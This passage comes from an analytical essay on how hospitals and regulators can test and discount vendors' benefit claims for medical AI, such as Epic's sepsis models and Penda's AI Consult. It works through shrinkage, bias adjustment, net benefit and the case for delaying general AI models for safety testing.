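Buyers know how they use the tools, but law firms compete, so a firm that has found the best product has no reason to tell its rivals. Hospitals in different regions don't compete for patients, so they should find it easier to share their findings, but they still have a free-rider problem. If a yearly side-by-side test of sepsis software cost $1 million, 500 hospitals could split it for $2,000 each, far less than any of them would spend on a local study. But each hospital would prefer that the others pay, since it would see the published results anyway. Restricting the results to paying members would solve this, but then other hospitals couldn't use them.

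Academics have fewer conflicts of interest, but journals reward new findings. Guha and colleagues point out that researchers get little credit for running an existing test on a newer system, which helps explain why outside evidence on medical AI so often concerns an old version. Governments can act for the public but often lack staff with the right skills. Guha and colleagues admire one exception, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested facial recognition systems repeatedly since 1994 on images it keeps private.

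They conclude that the right arrangement depends on the budget. A well-funded body could do everything itself, a moderately funded one could coordinate a group of vendors, buyers and academics, and a poorly funded one should give small grants to test tools that ordinary people use without expert help. In medicine, those grants would favor health chatbots and software that small hospitals run without tuning.

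Guha and colleagues think medicine is better placed than law, partly because hospitals have technical staff and partly because whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. Even if the correct answer is the same everywhere, the software's performance isn't, so one centrally funded test would not be enough.

Vendors could reasonably pay most of the cost of independent testing through fees, provided that they don't choose the tester. In Europe, a company that finds one notified body too demanding can switch to another, which gives these bodies a reason to be lenient. A fixed fee paid to a laboratory that the regulator assigns would remove that incentive. It would burden small companies more than large ones, so the fee might have to rise with sales.

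### The industry's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026), a reply to FDA's discussion paper, warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber does support judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and wants FDA to consider both when deciding how much evidence to expect.

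Matching evidence to risk is a good principle, and it partly addresses the complaint about cost. Software that sharpens a scan doesn't need a mortality trial. Detecting the likely benefit of Penda's tool would have taken a trial with far more patients than most small companies could pay for. But under the same principle, FDA should require more evidence than it now does for some products, including alerts and chatbots that people may rely on in an emergency.

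Delaying a product that works does harm, and all of the proposals cause some delay. Accuracy tests on stored cases add little delay, because a laboratory that already has the cases can run a new product on them in days or weeks. Outcome trials take years, which is the reason to allow them after a product goes on sale, as NICE does with its conditional recommendations.

The hardest objection to answer is that some products change faster than trials can report. The Swedish trial of Transpara took about five years to report its main result, while chatbot makers replace their models within months. A company that builds a device on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. FDA already lets a company get advance approval for a plan that covers future updates and how it will test them, and then make those updates without a new submission, but the company still does the testing.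 If the plan had to include a new test on a laboratory's secret cases before each major update, buyers would have a current independent measure of accuracy, though not of the effect on patients' health. The long trials would then have to establish whether a type of product helps patients at all, and a company could no longer rely on a trial's result for a new version that scored much worse than the one in the trial.

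## How much to discount a company's benefit claim

For a hospital or regulator that has only a company's figure, the simplest shortcut is to cut every claimed benefit by the same percentage before weighing it against the risks, but this would often be badly wrong. Outside tests of Epic's models provide enough numbers to show this and to work out what the percentage might be.

### A percentage from Epic's models

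An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, so the useful part of a claimed AUROC is whatever lies above 0.5. Comparing that part in the outside tests with the same part of Epic's figure gives the share of the claim that survived:

share surviving = (outside AUROC − 0.5) / (company AUROC − 0.5)

For readmission, Epic reported 0.73, and Patel and colleagues found a pooled value of 0.70 across outside tests. Subtracting 0.50 from each gives a share of 0.20 / 0.23, or 87%. Epic gave only a range for sepsis, so the table uses its midpoint.

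| Epic model | Company AUROC | Outside AUROC | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 87% |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 67% |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.795 | 0.65 | 51% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 44% |

The average is about 69%, which suggests a discount of 31%. This illustration uses one vendor's older models and is not a published estimate. Small choices also change the inputs. Patel and colleagues give the pooled figure for missed appointments as 0.62 in one place and 0.61 in another, and using the lower figure reduces the missed-appointments share to 41%. Using only the large study of older people for the end-of-life row would raise its share from 67% to 82%.

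Five products are also too few to predict a sixth with much precision. If the shares follow a bell curve, these values are so scattered that the 95% prediction range for the next product runs from about 0% to nearly 140%. A buyer who knew only this table could not rule out that the next model was useless or that it was better than advertised.

The standard 31% discount can be far off. It would have led a regulator to mark down an accurate claim about Epic's second sepsis model. Wong and colleagues (2026) attribute to the company a range of AUROCs with a midpoint of 0.845. Reducing the part above 0.5, the score expected by chance, by 31% predicts an outside AUROC of about 0.74. After local tuning, the four health systems got 0.82 to 0.92, which is 93% to 122% of the claimed improvement over chance.

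The same rule would have been too generous to the same model in another test. Tuttle and colleagues found all of the claimed benefit when they counted each hospital stay once, but only about 35% of it when they counted each prediction. The share therefore depends on how testers count results, not only on the software.

Even a correct percentage discount would apply only to the model's ability to rank patients. If a model's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by half as much as the company claimed, patients may get much less than half of the claimed benefit, or none.

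### Where a claimed benefit can shrink

It helps to split the discount into four parts and estimate each one separately:

expected benefit to patients = claimed benefit × selection × transfer × outcome × use

Each factor is the share of the benefit that remains after one step. Selection covers the gap between a company's typical result and the one it chose to publish. Transfer covers the move from the company's test sites to other hospitals. Outcome covers the step from a surrogate measure, such as fewer documented errors, to patients' health. Use covers the move from a study in which somebody encourages staff to follow the software to a clinic without that encouragement.

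A factor can be greater than 1, as transfer was for Epic's second sepsis model in Cleveland. It can also be zero, and then the other three don't matter. Separating the factors is useful even when the estimates are crude, because each loss calls for a different response. Registering studies in advance reduces selection, testing on local records measures transfer, and only a trial with patients can measure the outcome step. A hospital can improve use on its own through training.

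Evidence on the outcome step comes mostly from drugs. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* examined drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogate markers. The trials behind approval reported larger effects than later trials that measured outcomes patients care about, but there were only three later trials, and they rarely compared exactly the same treatments as the earlier ones. The article also cites a study of 324 heart disease trials from 2000 to 2005, in which trials whose main outcome was a surrogate were more likely to report a benefit. The direction is consistent, but we can't derive a percentage discount for medical software from these results.

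### Correcting for selected results

Companies announce statistically significant results in the treatment's favor, and this selection inflates the reported benefit even if every study is conducted honestly. Suppose a treatment's true effect equals the study's standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its estimate. The estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least about twice the true effect.

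van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured this exaggeration using 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. They found that a result that is only just significant typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the effect that the treatment really had. This doesn't mean that the researchers planned their trials badly, because most trials aim to detect a worthwhile effect and many treatments turn out to have a smaller one.

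Their correction, called shrinkage, needs only the reported effect b and its standard error s. Dividing b by s gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. The corrected effect is:

corrected effect = s × (expected signal-to-noise ratio, given z)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the true effect divided by s. Van Zwet and colleagues describe its distribution across the Cochrane trials as a mixture of four bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 0.64, 1.38, 2.18 and 5.56, which account for 32%, 31%, 30% and 7% of trials respectively. For a trial from a curve with standard deviation t, the expected signal-to-noise ratio is z × t² / (t² + 1). This keeps 29% of the reported effect for the narrowest curve and 97% for the widest. Because nobody knows which curve a given trial came from, the method averages the four results, giving more weight to curves that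 make the observed z more likely.

The next table applies this to the two Penda studies, with standard errors calculated from the published confidence intervals. The calculation uses logarithms, as is usual for ratios.

| Result with AI Consult | Reported effect | z | Share kept | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors, 2025 study | 12.7% fewer | 4.0 | 81% | 10.4% fewer |
| Diagnostic errors, 2025 study | 16.0% fewer | 3.3 | 76% | 12.4% fewer |
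| Errors in choosing tests, 2025 study | 10.3% fewer | 2.2 | 65% | 6.8% fewer |
| Odds of treatment failure, 2026 trial | 23% lower | 1.5 | 59% | 14% lower |

The discount is larger when the evidence is weaker, so a company can reduce it by running a bigger study. A flat percentage would not give the company this incentive.

Shrinkage assumes that the study was unbiased, so it corrects for lucky results but not for a lenient definition of error or graders who reward longer notes. It also treats a software study as a typical member of a large collection of mostly drug and treatment trials. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject that assumption, and suggest treating the result as a bound if there are good reasons for optimism or pessimism. For a company-funded study that measured only written records, the 81% is a sensible upper limit on how much of the claimed benefit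 to keep.

### Adjusting for bias

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to allow for a study's known weaknesses instead of ignoring them or throwing the study out. Assessors write down the exact question the decision depends on, then imagine a perfect version of each study. Differences between the real study and the perfect one are internal biases, such as graders who could guess which patients had the treatment. External biases are differences between the perfect study and the decision-maker's question, such as younger patients or a different dose.

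For each bias, assessors estimate how large an effect it could produce if the treatment did nothing. Each marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true answer as not. The ranges give an expected bias m and a variance v, which measures how unsure the assessors are. For a study with result y and standard error s, the adjustment is:

adjusted result = y − m

adjusted variance = s² + v

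To combine several studies, an analyst weights each adjusted result by 1 divided by its adjusted variance. If the results still differ by more than chance and the estimated biases can explain, the analyst adds a further term to every variance.

In an invented example, a company reports an AUROC of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.01, and a hospital's own test gives 0.82 with a standard error of 0.02. Ordinary pooling gives the company's larger study four times the weight of the hospital's and produces 0.88. But Yu and colleagues' review of radiology algorithms found losses on outside data that roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Adjusting for a company bias with those values lowers its result to 0.85 and raises the variance to 0.0037, compared with 0.0004 for the hospital's test. The pooled AUROC is then 0.82, and the hospital's test has about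 nine times the weight of the company's.

Subtracting 0.05 from the company's figure without increasing its variance would have given 0.84. So about two thirds of the correction comes from the subtraction, and the other third comes from increasing the variance to account for the large uncertainty about the size of the company's bias.

A company can't overcome this by running more studies of the same kind. In the model that Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, developed, studies with the same flaw also share an average bias that nobody knows exactly. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* writes out the model. For n studies of equal size, it implies:

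variance of the average = (s² + h²) / n + f²

Here h is how much the bias varies from study to study, and f is the uncertainty about the average bias. Only the first term shrinks as studies accumulate. If s is 0.01, h is 0.03 and f is 0.05, one company study leaves an uncertainty of 0.059 in the AUROC, ten leave 0.051 and a hundred leave 0.050. One independent test of moderate size would add more information than the ninety-nine company studies after the first.

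According to the *Review*, estimates of bias can come from expert judgment, outside data or statistical modeling. One early scheme gave randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. Outside data are preferable, but few studies measure how much a particular flaw distorts results, and hardly any do so for medical AI. The *Review* also warns that any error in the experts' judgment will carry over into the adjusted result.

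Turner and colleagues tested how much the result depends on who judges the biases. They reanalyzed eight studies of an injection that prevents some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was randomized. Four of the researchers judged the biases separately, and their final odds ratios were 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. Assessors who all worked on the same paper may agree more than a company and its critics would. The work took at least 11 hours per study in total, which is little time for a national regulator but could be too much for a small hospital comparing 20 products.

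Adjusting for bias can increase an estimated benefit as well as reduce it. In that example, the benefit became slightly larger, with the odds ratio moving from 0.28 to 0.25, partly because some studies had given a weaker course of the injection than the one under consideration. The variance almost tripled, but the case for the injection remained strong.

### Penda's claim, step by step

Korom and colleagues (2025) forecast that if Penda used AI Consult in all of its 400,000 yearly visits, it would avoid treatment errors in about 28,900 of them. The rough calculation below applies the four factors to that number.

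| Step | Share kept | What remains per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | | 28,900 treatment errors avoided |
| Selection | 82% | 23,700 errors avoided |
| Transfer | 100% | 23,700 errors avoided |
| Outcome | 1 in 28 | 850 treatment failures avoided |
| Use without coaching | 34% | 290 treatment failures avoided |

The selection factor compares the shrunken estimate of 10.4% with the original 12.7%. There is no discount for transfer because the forecast concerns the same clinics, and the later trial again found better notes and plans. The outcome factor assumes, as before, that about one treatment error in 28 leads to a treatment failure. The use factor compares the 4.3% reduction in errors before Penda began coaching its staff with the 12.7% reduction afterward. The 4.3% figure is very uncertain, and its confidence interval includes zero.

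Almost all of the claimed benefit is therefore lost in the last two steps, though much of the drop in the outcome step happens only because most errors do no lasting harm. The final estimate is 0.7 fewer failures per 1,000 visits, or about 2 with continued coaching. Both are within the range estimated in the randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, but so is no benefit at all. That trial also found no difference in patients' satisfaction, and officers without the tool were somewhat more likely to identify people at risk of type 2 diabetes.

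Even with its claimed benefit discounted by 99%, the tool might still be worth having. At the trial's cost of 4 cents per patient, the model fees would be $16,000 a year, or about $55 for each failure avoided, not counting software and training. Because a large cut to the claimed benefit of a cheap tool can matter less than a small cut for an expensive one, regulators need to know the cost and the harm as well as the discounted benefit.

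### A claim that passes until someone discounts it

Net benefit combines a test's accuracy with the consequences of acting on it. It comes from decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether using a model leads to better decisions than treating everyone or no one. The formula, as given by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, is:

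net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of patients with the condition. The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct alert. If a hospital will have staff examine at most ten patients to find one case, it accepts up to nine false alarms for each correct alert, so w is 1/9. Net benefit is measured in correct alerts per patient, so a net benefit of 0.02 is as good as finding 20 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

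The first Epic sepsis model provides a worked example. At Michigan, 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these and raised 159 false alarms. If its AUROC had been 0.795, the middle of Epic's range, it would have flagged about 39 of the 66 with the same number of false alarms, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis. (The same assumption, with the outside AUROC of 0.65, gives 34% sensitivity, close to the 33% that the Michigan researchers measured.)

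| Most patients staff would examine to find one case | Net benefit per 1,000 stays, company's AUROC | Net benefit, as measured | Net benefit of examining everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +12 | −5 | −89 |
| 10 | +21 | +4 | −37 |
| 20 | +30 | +14 | +17 |

The alert is the best choice in every row at the accuracy the company claims, but only in the middle row at the accuracy measured. A hospital whose nurses can examine at most seven patients per case would do better without the alert, and one willing to examine 20 would do better checking everyone.

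The net benefit in the middle row also falls, to −13, if the hospital counts only patients whom clinicians had not already treated in time. The model flagged about 5 such patients per 1,000 stays, and the false alarms cancel out the value of 18 correct alerts. This test is harsh, because an alert for an overlooked patient is worth more than the average alert, and a hospital might accept more than nine false alarms for it. But a company that counts every correct alert as a benefit includes many that changed nothing.

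Vickers and colleagues also describe how to subtract the burden of running the software. A hospital decides how many patients it would be willing to test to find one case if the software were perfect. If it would test 500, it subtracts 1/500, or 2 per 1,000, which would halve the +4 in the table.

They add that, in principle, the option with the highest expected net benefit is the right one, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. So a regulator who has already reduced a claimed benefit to its expected value shouldn't then reject the product because the reduced benefit is no longer significant, since that would count the same uncertainty twice.

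### Objections to discounting

A flat discount favors companies that exaggerate. Suppose two products each prevent 10 errors per 100 visits, but one company claims 10 and the other claims 14. After a 30% discount, the claims fall to 7 and 9.8, so a buyer would choose the second company's product. The honest company then has a reason to inflate its next figure, and if it does, the regulator needs a larger discount.

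This is a decisive objection to discounting every company's claim by the same percentage, but it applies less to a discount that depends on the evidence. Under Turner and colleagues' method, a result from an outside test would have a small expected bias and little added variance, so a company could get nearly full credit for its claim by letting outsiders test it.

Such a method can still penalize a company for being open. A company that reports that its graders knew which notes came from AI users gives assessors a reason to mark it down, which a rival can avoid by saying nothing about its graders. The checklist that Turner and colleagues use allows "unclear" as an answer. To avoid rewarding silence, assessors would have to mark that answer down at least as much as an admitted flaw.

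Another objection is that a discount can harm patients by keeping a good product from them. A 31% discount on Epic's deterioration index would have been almost entirely a mistake, and a hospital that rejected the index because of it might have missed patients who were getting worse. This is a valid objection to flat discounts, but the alternative to discounting is usually to wait for a trial, which delays every product, not just the ones a regulator misjudges. With a discounted claim, a regulator can decide the same day and change the decision when better evidence arrives, as long as approval did not remove the company's reason to collect that evidence.

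A more troubling objection is that companies also report their own products' harms, and may undercount them. If a product's claimed benefit is worth 10 and its claimed harm 4, the claimed net gain is 6. Discounting only the benefit by 30% reduces the gain to 3. But if the company recorded only half of the harm, the true harm is 8 and the product does more harm than good. Most proposals to discount benefits treat harms as known, although harms are often harder to detect. Clinicians may not report an error that software caused, or may not know that the software caused it.

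In the Penda trial, reviewers judged that none of the serious adverse events among the 4,693 patients in the tool's group resulted from it, but a trial of that size can't rule out rare harm. When a study observes no events, a common rule of thumb sets the upper 95% limit at 3 divided by the number of patients, which here is about 6 per 10,000. Over 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 260 serious events, close to the 290 treatment failures the tool might prevent after its claimed benefit is discounted. The true number is probably far smaller, though Agweyu and colleagues say their data can't show that the tool is as safe as usual care. A regulator that reduced the benefit to 290 but counted the harm as zero would be holding the benefit claim to a stricter standard of proof than the safety claim.

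To treat benefit and harm consistently, a regulator can ask how the company looked for harms, who judged them and how many patients it followed, and then widen the range for harm as it does for benefit. For some products this will make the decision less clear, which fairly reflects the evidence.

### When to demand a test instead

Discounting a company's claim is a substitute for evidence, so it makes little sense when the evidence is easy to get. Whether to discount the claim or test it depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how long a test would delay the benefit.

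The hospital in the first row of the net benefit table gains 12 per 1,000 stays if the claim is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Suppose it has 40,000 stays a year, expects to use the software for three years, and thinks the two cases equally likely. If it turns the alerts on immediately, its expected gain is 3.5 per 1,000 stays, or 420 over the three years. If it first runs the software silently for three months and then adopts it only if the claim is right, the expected gain is 660. Under these assumptions, the test would be worth doing even if it took a year.

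If the hospital is 90% sure of the claim, immediate use becomes the better choice. It gains about 1,240 on average, compared with about 1,190 for testing first, because three months of delay loses more benefit than the small chance of a mistake. The test is worth doing only if it takes less than about seven weeks. A vendor with a good record in outside tests should therefore face shorter tests. Stored records suit these tests because a hospital can run software on them in days without delaying anything.

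For Penda's tool, a conclusive trial would be too large for most vendors to afford, so discounting the company's claim is the better choice, perhaps while using the tool and continuing to collect data. For mammogram software, testing a new version's accuracy on stored images costs little, so a regulator has little reason to guess it. The same product can need both a test for the transfer step and a discount for the outcome step.

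A company's refusal to take a cheap test is also evidence against its claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of 100 products perform as claimed, and that the makers of 80% of these agree to a test, compared with 40% of the makers of the other 30. The refusals then cover 14 products that perform as claimed and 18 that don't, so a product whose maker refuses has a 44% chance of performing as claimed, down from 70%. A small company might refuse because it lacks staff. But if testing costs a company almost nothing, a regulator could reasonably give an untested claim no credit. That would be too harsh if the only possible test were a five-year trial.

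### Medical benefits claimed for general AI models

Some companies cite health benefits to argue that more capable AI in general is worth having. Unlike a sepsis alert, a general model also writes code, answers legal questions and may help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Governments deciding whether to require safety testing or delay such a model then have to weigh medical benefits against risks unrelated to medicine.

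Microsoft AI's 2025 announcement of its diagnostic software illustrates the benefit half of this argument. Microsoft says that health spending is nearly 20% of the American economy and that up to a quarter of it may be wasted, and suggests that AI could reduce unnecessary costs. It also reports more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across its consumer products. The first two figures describe the size of the problem and the third describes demand, but none measures a benefit from AI. The announcement's own evidence on savings is a simulated bill for 304 unusual cases. Microsoft does say that evidence from real clinics and suitable regulation are needed before wider use, but it does not weigh the benefits against any wider risk.

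Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much larger forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to document a system's potential benefits as well as its risks, but it doesn't provide a method for discounting a benefit that nobody has observed yet.

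The statistical tools mostly don't work on forecasts. Shrinkage needs an estimate and a standard error, and a forecast has neither. Bias adjustment needs a study that assessors can compare with an ideal one. A forecast can still be judged by the steps it depends on. The model must find something useful, the finding must hold up in patients, a regulator must approve it, and health systems must pay for it and use it. If there are five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the forecast has about a 33% chance of coming true.

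This method is easy to abuse, because an analyst can make any forecast look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps that are each 80% likely give an overall probability of 11%. The steps also aren't independent, since a drug that works very well will have less trouble with approval and payment. The method is better for finding the step that most needs evidence than for producing a precise probability. The same applies to forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on several things going wrong in sequence.

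Such a decision should also count only the benefit that would not happen otherwise. If a narrower tool could do the same job, its benefit is not a reason for or against using the general model. The Swedish screening trial, for example, used software that reads mammograms and can't help anyone write malicious code. Penda's older rule-based reminders had already raised adherence to guidelines at its clinics to over 90%, so only the improvement beyond that supports using a general model there. Some benefits seem to need general models. Korom and colleagues explain that the older reminders couldn't cover the wide variety of patients at Penda. In Microsoft's diagnostic test, most of the accuracy came from the underlying general model.

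That still doesn't show that medicine needs the next, more powerful model. Penda used GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly enough for officers to act on its advice. Korom and colleagues, seven of whom worked at OpenAI, write that the main bottleneck in health AI is "no longer better models" but putting existing ones into practice. If they are right, delaying a new general model by some months would do little harm to clinics like Penda's. Drug discovery or difficult diagnoses may be different, since newer models have scored far higher on Microsoft's cases than older ones. A company that claims medical benefits for a new model should therefore specify which use needs it and what existing models can't do.

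The size of the benefit also depends on what the government is deciding. Most proposals would delay a model or attach conditions to it, not ban it forever, so only the benefit during the delay is lost. Suppose a company predicts that its next model will save 100,000 lives a year, and a government considers three months of extra safety testing. If the prediction is right, the delay would lose 25,000 lives. If the prediction has a 20% chance of coming true on schedule, and half of the benefit could come from narrower tools or existing models, the expected loss is 2,500 lives. Now suppose the testing lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 1,000, which saves 10,000 lives on average. The government would release the model immediately if it used the company's figure, but would test it first if it used the discounted one.

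If the testing lowers the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average, and immediate release is still better after the discount. Nobody can measure either probability well. A government that divides a company's medical forecast by ten but accepts a safety advocate's risk estimate without question would make the same mistake as one that does the reverse.
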